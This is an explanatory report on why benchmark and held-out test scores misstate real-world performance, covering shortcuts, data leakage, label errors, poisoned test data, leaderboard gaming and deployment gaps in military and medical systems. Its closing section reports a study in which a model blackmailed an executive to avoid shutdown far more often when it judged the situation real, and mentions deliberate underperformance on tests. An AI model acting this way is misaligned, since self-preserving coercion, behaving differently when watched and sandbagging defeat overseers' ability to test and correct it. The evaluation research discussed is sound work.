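Classifiers can learn shortcuts from sound as well as images. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn a new kind of sound from one or five examples. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the researchers gave sounds the background of a different class.

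Testers can look for a shortcut by checking cases where it gives the wrong answer, such as trucks on grass, but only if they already suspect that the model relies on tarmac. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a method that doesn't require testers to suspect a particular shortcut. It applies a fixed alteration to each training input and checks whether the finished model changes its answer. The model's answers tend to stay the same on examples that fit the shortcut, because one simple rule covers them all. They change much more often on the exceptions, which the model had to fit one by one.

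Kumar tried this on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which researchers combined birds with backgrounds that usually, but not always, matched their habitat. An ordinary model got 57.3 percent right in its worst group. Giving more weight to the examples the method picked out raised this to 80.8 percent. Using the true groups gave 85.8 percent. Waterbirds has one strong, deliberate shortcut, so the method may work less well on accidental ones.

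Held-out data can also mislead developers who are trying to remove a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared repair methods and found that validation scores, averaged over the groups, considerably overestimated how well the repaired models did on test data. In one face-image task, the validation score favoured the wrong setting. Exceptions to a shortcut are rare by definition, so a validation set may contain very few. If it contains only two, a developer who tries many settings will eventually find one that gets both right by luck.

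### Models that match on held-out data and diverge elsewhere

Sometimes the training data allow a good solution, but also many others that score just as well on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

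where β is the rate of transmission and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, the rate is 0.1 a day. If β is 0.5 and D is 2.5, it is also 0.1. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, including any days that the forecaster holds out. But the equations put the peak at about 15 percent of the population infected at once in the first version and about 2 percent in the second.

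The researchers then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The standard deviation of the 50 models' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The researchers found no reliable relation between a model's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the model that scored best on the ordinary test would not have helped them find the one that handles pixelation best.

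They repeated the experiment with ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions behaved alike on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed more on images from a fifth type. There were only 287 images from the fifth type, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but chance would not easily explain the increase in variation between versions.

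If the ink marks improve the held-out score, every well-trained model will probably use them, so retraining with a new seed won't remove the shortcut. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, one of the 50 models may already be good enough, but to find it the developers need a test under new conditions, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Koh and colleagues looked for it in *WILDS* and found that results from repeated training runs varied about as much under new conditions (an average standard deviation of 2.6 points) as under familiar ones (2.0 points). They suggest that this may be because they trained on data from many places and chose their settings using validation data from places outside the training set.

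### When familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Models that score higher on ordinary held-out tests usually also do better after a shift, which is the best argument for these tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each on held-out data from the familiar population and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

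For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. R² measures how closely the points fit the line, and equals 1 if the fit is perfect.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New images from Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A later collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
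| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Training a model for longer, using more of the same data or changing its size moved it along the line relating ordinary held-out scores to scores under the new conditions, but not off it. In these cases, a developer who improves the ordinary held-out score can expect the score under the new conditions to improve too.

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of two classes whose examples form two overlapping clouds. The shift brings the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a straight boundary, the accuracies then satisfy approximately

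Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the accuracy scale near its ends, so that 50 percent becomes 0, about 84 percent becomes 1 and about 98 percent becomes 2. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 94 percent accuracy drops to about 86 percent, and a model with 90 percent drops to about 82 percent.

The better model is still better, but if the customer requires 90 percent, both now fail. The familiar scores alone could not have predicted this, because they contain no information about α or γ. The same is true of the ImageNet models, for which Recht and colleagues found the line

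new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. An original score of 80 percent corresponds to about 69 percent on the new images, but the researchers could work out the line only after testing many models on those images. A buyer who has to choose between two models can often rely on a held-out test from familiar conditions. Someone who has to certify that a model will reach 90 percent in winter needs at least some winter data.

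The formula also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model. A shift caused by weather fits this assumption better than one caused by an adversary. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

Even for choosing between models, the line works best when their scores are far apart. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 21 to 83 percent. The 50 models that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed by only tenths of a point, too little for the line to be useful in predicting which would do better on pixelated images.

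### Shifts that break the pattern

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. When they added a common form of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, which fits their theory. But someone planning to use a model cannot assume that the changes caused by dirt or a software update will have that structure.

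The model that does better on familiar data sometimes does worse after the shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in several real datasets. In such cases, developers who choose models by their scores on familiar data will miss the best ones for the new conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

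A good overall correlation may also hide exceptions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern fails, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). According to MIT LIDS's *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the best scores on familiar data tended to get wrong. They separated these from examples that are simply hard to classify.

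A search for exceptions in a large enough dataset will probably find some by chance. But the groups that Salaudeen and colleagues found had coherent content, so chance is a less likely explanation. Their result weakens the common inference from Miller and colleagues' work that a straight line means shortcuts do little harm in practice.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled data, so that testers would not have to label winter photographs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when a dataset's subgroups involve a strong shortcut. On subgroups without one, they ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The methods are therefore least reliable where an ordinary held-out test is most likely to mislead, so testers who suspect a shortcut still have to collect and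 label examples from the new conditions.

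## How can the held-out set itself be at fault?

The calculations behind a test score assume that the test examples are new to the model and correctly labelled. Developers can violate both assumptions without noticing, and an adversary can do so on purpose. The score is then often too high, so a degraded model can look sound.

### Duplicates

Leakage happens when information about the test examples reaches a model or its developers before the test. The simplest kind is duplication. An aircraft camera may photograph the same truck many times, and a random split will put some of these photographs in the training data and others in the test set. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test photographs have a near-copy in the training data, and the model gets all 400 right from memory. If it is 88 percent accurate on the rest, its score is

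0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 100 = 90.4 percent

and it passes a 90 percent requirement that it should fail. The copies also hide part of any loss. If accuracy on new photographs drops from 94 to 88 percent, the score falls by only 4.8 points.

Some public benchmarks have little left once the overlap is removed. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines an ultrasound benchmark in which only nine frames had no detected match elsewhere. Even those nine may show people who also appear in the training data, because the images carry no participant identifiers. Developers can avoid most duplicates by keeping all images from one patient or flight on the same side of the split.

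### Benchmark questions in training data

Language models learn from text collected from the web, where many benchmarks are published, so test questions can end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: web crawlers copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions with solutions, and some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their scores. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions can still point to the answer.

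*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this contamination in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model reproduced it in full, with the reference answer. They recalculated each model's score on 20 benchmarks with no credit for leaked questions.

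| Base model | Leaked problems in HumanEval, a programming test | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked questions earn no credit. It even reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems. But giving no credit is harsh, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE would still come first if it could have earned about 70 percent of the lost points without having seen the questions. The strict matching rule also misses paraphrased questions, so there may be more leakage than it detects. The original ranking is therefore unreliable, and the corrected one may also be wrong.

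Contamination can hide degradation, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can keep its score while getting worse at solving new problems.

### Tuning against one test set

Information can also leak through the developers' choices. When they test several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, they select partly for luck. If 30 versions are all 94 percent accurate and their sampling errors on 2,000 photographs are independent, the best score will typically be about one percentage point too high.

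*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how much reusing a held-out set can inflate measured accuracy. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to label new examples correctly more than half the time. A simulated analyst picked 500 of the numbers that correlated by chance with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63 percent.

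The size of the error follows from the selection rule. By chance, the chosen numbers have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. This is tiny, but combining 500 of them gives

accuracy ≈ Φ(0.015 × √500) ≈ Φ(0.34) ≈ 63 percent

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. On fresh data, the same classifier is right half the time.

Later work suggests that ordinary reuse does much less damage. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such damage in their new ImageNet photographs. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

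Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on test data by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best one twice, once using validation data and once using the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 points on average, depending on the task and type of model. When they tuned every model this way, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places, and the differences within those pairs were smaller than the noise.

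Reusing a test set may therefore do little harm when a buyer is choosing between models that developers tuned in the same way. It matters more when a customer compares a score with a requirement, because 2.8 points would be most of the truck model's four-point margin. Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, so a developer who studies each result before choosing the next settings could overfit more.

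A dishonest developer can do much more damage, even if the test data stay hidden. Allouah and Duchi submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each question to one of two language models, to simulated leaderboards based on four real benchmarks. They then used the reported results to combine the routers into a final entry. In 95 percent of trials where the leaderboard released some task-by-task results, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The figure was 49 percent when the leaderboard released only new record overall scores. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, which is a lot for one developer but not for a popular benchmark. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles of the ARC Prize.

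The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one as validation data. The 2015 experiment also tried a "reusable holdout", a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the training and held-out scores are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. This prevented the false 63 percent result.

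### Wrong labels and shared flaws

Trained annotators relabeled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Without those images, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 72.5 percent with the old labels and 77.6 percent with the new ones. EVA-02, an image classifier trained with ImageNet labels, scored 91.3 and 91.4 percent, respectively. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, because with the new labels, naming any of the main objects in a picture counts as correct.

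The wrong labels affected EVA-02's score, even though it barely changed. A model that is always right can score at most 91.4 percent on the old test, and EVA-02 almost reached that limit despite making many real mistakes. Based on the published figures, at least 1,300 of its "correct" answers matched a wrong label. It presumably learned some of these errors from the training images, which people had labelled in a similar way.

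Any flaw that runs through a whole source can have this effect, such as labellers always missing trucks under trees. New benchmarks can also inherit mistakes from older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

Label errors can affect models' scores more than their rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of difficult ImageNet pictures, but the ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.90). By contrast, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction on BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries.

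### Tampering with test data

The Department of Defense's manual defines data poisoning broadly enough to include manipulation of validation and test data. An attacker may not need separate access to the test set. Suppose someone relabels 300 photographs of fuel trucks as "no truck" in a collection of 10,000, before the developers split it into training and test sets. About 60 of the false labels end up among the 2,000 test photographs. The model learns to label fuel trucks "no truck", which matches the false test labels, and it scores 94 percent. A model that recognised every fuel truck and did equally well on everything else would score only 91 percent, so the test would rank the corrupted model higher.

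The same can happen with a backdoor. If the attacker adds falsely labelled pictures with a trigger before the split, the test set will contain the trigger too, and the model will score higher for responding to it. Someone who inspected the test pictures might notice the false labels, but the score alone wouldn't reveal them. Buying data from a reputable supplier reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An attacker may tamper with the data before the supplier obtains them or in transit, as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out.

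An attacker who can reach only the test set can hide a weakness by removing the examples that would expose it. The truck model that fails in fog scores 93.2 percent on the full test, but 94 percent if someone deletes the 40 foggy photographs. Deleting them barely changes the error bars, but testers can no longer report accuracy in fog. Replacing the foggy photographs with clear ones would be harder to notice, because the total would still be 2,000. Testers can guard against both by recording how many photographs of each kind the set should contain and storing a digital fingerprint of the files, which will no longer match if anyone alters them.

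Merely reading the test set also helps an adversary, who can see which conditions nobody tests and choose a trigger that appears in none of the photographs. The attacker can also adjust a poisoned model until it passes the test. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify which examples in a test set are easiest to poison, using only information about a clean model. They intended it to help defenders protect vulnerable examples, but an attacker could use it to choose targets. The National Academies committee concludes that the Air Force will have to rely on cyber defences to keep adversaries away from training and test data and to stop them from querying its models.

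### Sequestered tests

In a sequestered test, an independent body holds the data, runs the developer's model on them and returns only the results. This prevents developers from inspecting the test examples or training on them, and makes it harder for anyone outside that body to tamper with them.

The Defense Department uses independent test datasets, which developers never see, as held-out sets. Under the department's manual, the programme manager and the testers appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the data. The manual also provides for the dataset to grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which the system is used. The added examples make the test more realistic, but they can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Testers who want to detect degradation should therefore keep the older examples as a fixed subset and report the results on them separately.

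TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, evaluated detectors on data withheld from their developers. Each test example was a whole model, and the detector had to estimate whether it contained a backdoor. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave the research teams a training set and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. NIST also limited how often each team could submit. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test models to the teams would have let people study them by hand, whereas the aim was to develop automatic detectors.

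The organisers later checked for overfitting by running detectors from one round on all three sets. Several detectors did much better on the training models than on the secret ones, including one team's early entries, which did very well on the training models but poorly on both the test and holdout sets. But detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to extract information about the test models. This is encouraging evidence for sequestering, although it comes from a few teams in a single round.

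NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is also sequestered. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, from three tasks to hundreds, and to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. Developers who submit many versions of a model could still learn some information about the data from the published scores.

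### What secrecy cannot repair

A test set without foggy photographs is equally unrepresentative whether it is secret or public. TrojAI's organisers saw a similar problem when they ran detectors on models from other rounds of the programme. One team's detector did well on the secret models from its own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, even though all three rounds involved image classifiers. NIST likewise warns against expecting results from its new programme to carry over to new data and tasks.

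Keeping a test set hidden doesn't correct its labels either. BIRD has a public development set and a hidden test set. *SALUS* (2026) compared systems whose scores on the public set were too close to separate statistically, and found that they kept their order on the hidden set far more often than chance would predict. Small but real differences in ability could explain some of this. The same pattern would also appear if both sets contained the same kinds of labelling mistakes and the same systems gained points by matching them. Someone would have to check the hidden labels independently to find out.

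## How far does performance in use differ from benchmark performance?

Even a held-out set with correct labels and no leaked examples tests a model on its own, on inputs chosen in advance. In use, the model may receive different inputs, users may judge success by a different measure, other equipment may slow it down, and people may do something unexpected with its output. Any of these can make performance worse than the test score.

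Few organisations publish both benchmark results and measurements of performance in use. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, write that real-world performance often falls short of laboratory results, perhaps partly because test scenarios are unrealistic. Where data are sensitive, developers can rarely get enough real examples, so they train on simplified ones. The researchers, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, add that practitioners tend to describe the most compelling failures at workshops instead of in papers. Published cases vary a lot in quality.

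### A targeting program and a second sensor

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, when its sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle. When it was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

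The 90 percent in the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated in its news summary, was the program's own confidence in its answers. Readers could easily mistake it for accuracy and conclude that accuracy fell from 90 to 25 percent. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor, so readers can't calculate the drop.

Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors. An analyst who receives 100 identifications with 90 percent confidence would expect about 10 to be wrong, but here about 75 were. An analyst who double-checked only low-confidence answers would miss most of the errors.

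This is weak evidence because it is an official's spoken account, not a published test. Simpson did not say how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a correct answer. The program was still experimental, although Military Times later wrote that it had scored 25 percent "in real conditions".

The inputs clearly differed, and Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from the account which of them mattered. The measure of success may have changed too, if the program had to find every missile in a picture to be counted as correct. Nothing in the account suggests problems with other equipment or with the people using the output.

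Defense One does not name the program, so it is hard to find out what happened to it. Simpson did not want the Air Force to give up on such software. Later figures are available for Maven, a different system that the Pentagon uses to find objects in images. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven's accuracy is about 60 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are third-hand, but they include a human comparison, which Simpson's account lacks.

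### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of the model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis. Its recall was therefore 33 percent (843/2,552), and its precision was 12 percent (843/6,971). About 80 percent of its classifications were correct, but a program that never raised an alert would have been correct 93 percent of the time.

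The model's AUC was 0.63. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) notes that Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The validation is far stronger evidence than Simpson's remarks because it states its definitions and covers many patients, but it concerns only one health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

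Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

A later study shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits using three established definitions. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, but the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. The 0.09 spread is about half the gap between 0.63 and the top of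 Epic's original range, although none of the three definitions relies on billing codes.

The patients also differed between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

A third problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' actions, such as giving antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. Like the ink marks around suspicious moles, this shortcut can raise the score on stored records without giving anyone a useful warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. In the 2021 validation,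 the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

The validation did not measure how staff responded to the alerts. But there were about seven false alarms for every correct one, so it would be understandable if staff started to ignore the alerts.

Epic then replaced the model. The new version uses a different learning method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that, according to the company, did not exist when it developed the first model.

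In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems after it went into use. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

| Version and setting | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside validation | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were right |
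|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First version, four health systems | – | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Second version, four health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

(For the last two rows, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model found 60 percent of cases.)

Epic's figures for the second version roughly match the outside ones, so developers' results can agree with results in use when both sides use the same definition and the model fits local patients. The second version also seems to rely less on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before doctors showed any such signs, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger effect at another health system, where the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they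 used only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model found. The new model often has no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1 percent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model found about 42 percent of all cases (0.699 × 60).

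The threshold needed to find 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Vaidya reported for TechTarget that Epic says it advises customers to validate and customise such models locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph of a patient's retina. Google had developed a model that did this within minutes. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the model was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory.

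Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). This kind of study is good for finding out why a system causes trouble, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

The inputs were worse than in the laboratory. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images for low quality. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8 to 39 percent for the share of images rejected.

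An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected images hides this problem. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 photographs, and the model rejects 210 and gets 90 percent of the rest right. Its accuracy is 90 percent by that measure, but only 711 of the 1,000 photographs get a correct answer.

Slow internet connections delayed screening at several clinics because the system had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

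The rules for using the output made matters worse. Patients whose photographs the model rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing images to get the model to accept them. According to Google researcher Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team changed this rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patients' records and referred only the patients who needed it.

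The model's accuracy held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on its use in screening 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the model was 94.7 percent accurate and the specialists who checked the images were 93.5 percent accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The model found 91.4 percent of cases and the specialists found 84.8 percent. Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the model's performance, apparently this one. So nurses and patients were struggling with the service around the model while it was classifying images about as well as a specialist, and no held-out set of photographs would have revealed their difficulties.

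Google funded the Thai study and helped carry it out, but later evidence from India is also good. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. The system had detected 97.0 percent of severe cases and correctly classified 96.4 percent of patients without severe disease (its specificity). *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the model has now provided more than a million screenings.

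### Language models and agents at work

A language model's performance depends on its user, who both writes the input and acts on the output. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the laboratory. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help with a medical problem got worse results than with a Google search, because of how they described the problem.

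Lobentanzer collects trials that compare expected with measured benefits. In one, METR, a research group that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in their own software projects. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster, but the tools made them 19 percent slower. Even afterwards, they believed they had been 20 percent faster. In another trial, programmers who used an AI assistant built a simple web server 56 percent faster than those who did not. The web server was a self-contained task, like a benchmark question, whereas METR's programmers worked on large projects that they knew well, with context that the tools lacked. METR's trial dates from early 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since then, so it is better evidence of why a gap arises than of how large it is today.

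AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the notes, show how infrequent use can reduce a tool's measured benefit. Microsoft had advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per appointment. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time spent on notes, while a competitor, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5 percent. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of appointments. If Nabla's whole effect came from the appointments where it was used, it cut note-writing time in them by nearly 30 percent, so it may have worked fairly well when doctors used it.

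Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, found a disconnect between benchmark results and usefulness in 28 documented cases, which may not be typical because they are not a random sample. They identify three recurring causes: a convenient measure replaces the real goal, a short-term result is taken for a lasting one, and an average hides poor results for one group. Lobentanzer gives an example of the second cause. Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 percent on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5 percent for those who had studied without it.

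Average scores are especially uninformative for general-purpose models because their abilities are uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long task.

An average score can also be high when no single piece of work is good enough to use. If every research report a model writes scores 80 percent but misses the main finding, the average is 80 percent and an employer can't use any of the reports.

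The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well AI agents do freelance work. Agents attempt projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

The index is a benchmark too, though a more realistic one than a set of exam questions. Its projects come with finished human work for comparison, whereas a client with a new project has only the agent's result. Even if an agent succeeded on 40 percent of projects, someone would still have to find out which ones failed. A score like 2.5 percent can also go out of date quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before.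 Anyone who reports a gap between benchmark performance and real work should therefore say when it was measured.

### Models that recognise a test

A test score indicates performance in use only if the model treats an input the same way whether it comes from a tester or a user. A truck detector does this, but a language model may not, because it can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

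Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests it takes. If it misbehaves at rate p when it recognises a test and at rate q when it doesn't, testers will measure

measured rate = r × p + (1 − r) × q

If the model recognizes real use as real, its rate in that setting is q. More test questions give a more precise estimate of the measured rate, but they don't bring that rate closer to q, even if the questions are perfectly representative.

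In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured a large difference between a model's behavior when it stated that it was being tested and when it stated that the situation was real. They put Claude Opus 4, then the company's leading model, in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test before it acted. It used blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1 percent of those in which it stated that the situation was real.

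With these two rates, a model that recognised 90 percent of its tests would have a measured rate of about 11 percent, a fifth of its rate in situations it classified as real. It would resemble a model with a backdoor triggered by ordinary use, except that no attacker would have had to plant it.

The experiment doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. They also tested only one model in one contrived scenario. Still, the difference is large enough that testers can't assume the two rates are equal. A test can also underestimate a model's capability, since a model that deliberately underperforms on it will be more capable in use.

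### Ranking models and catching regressions

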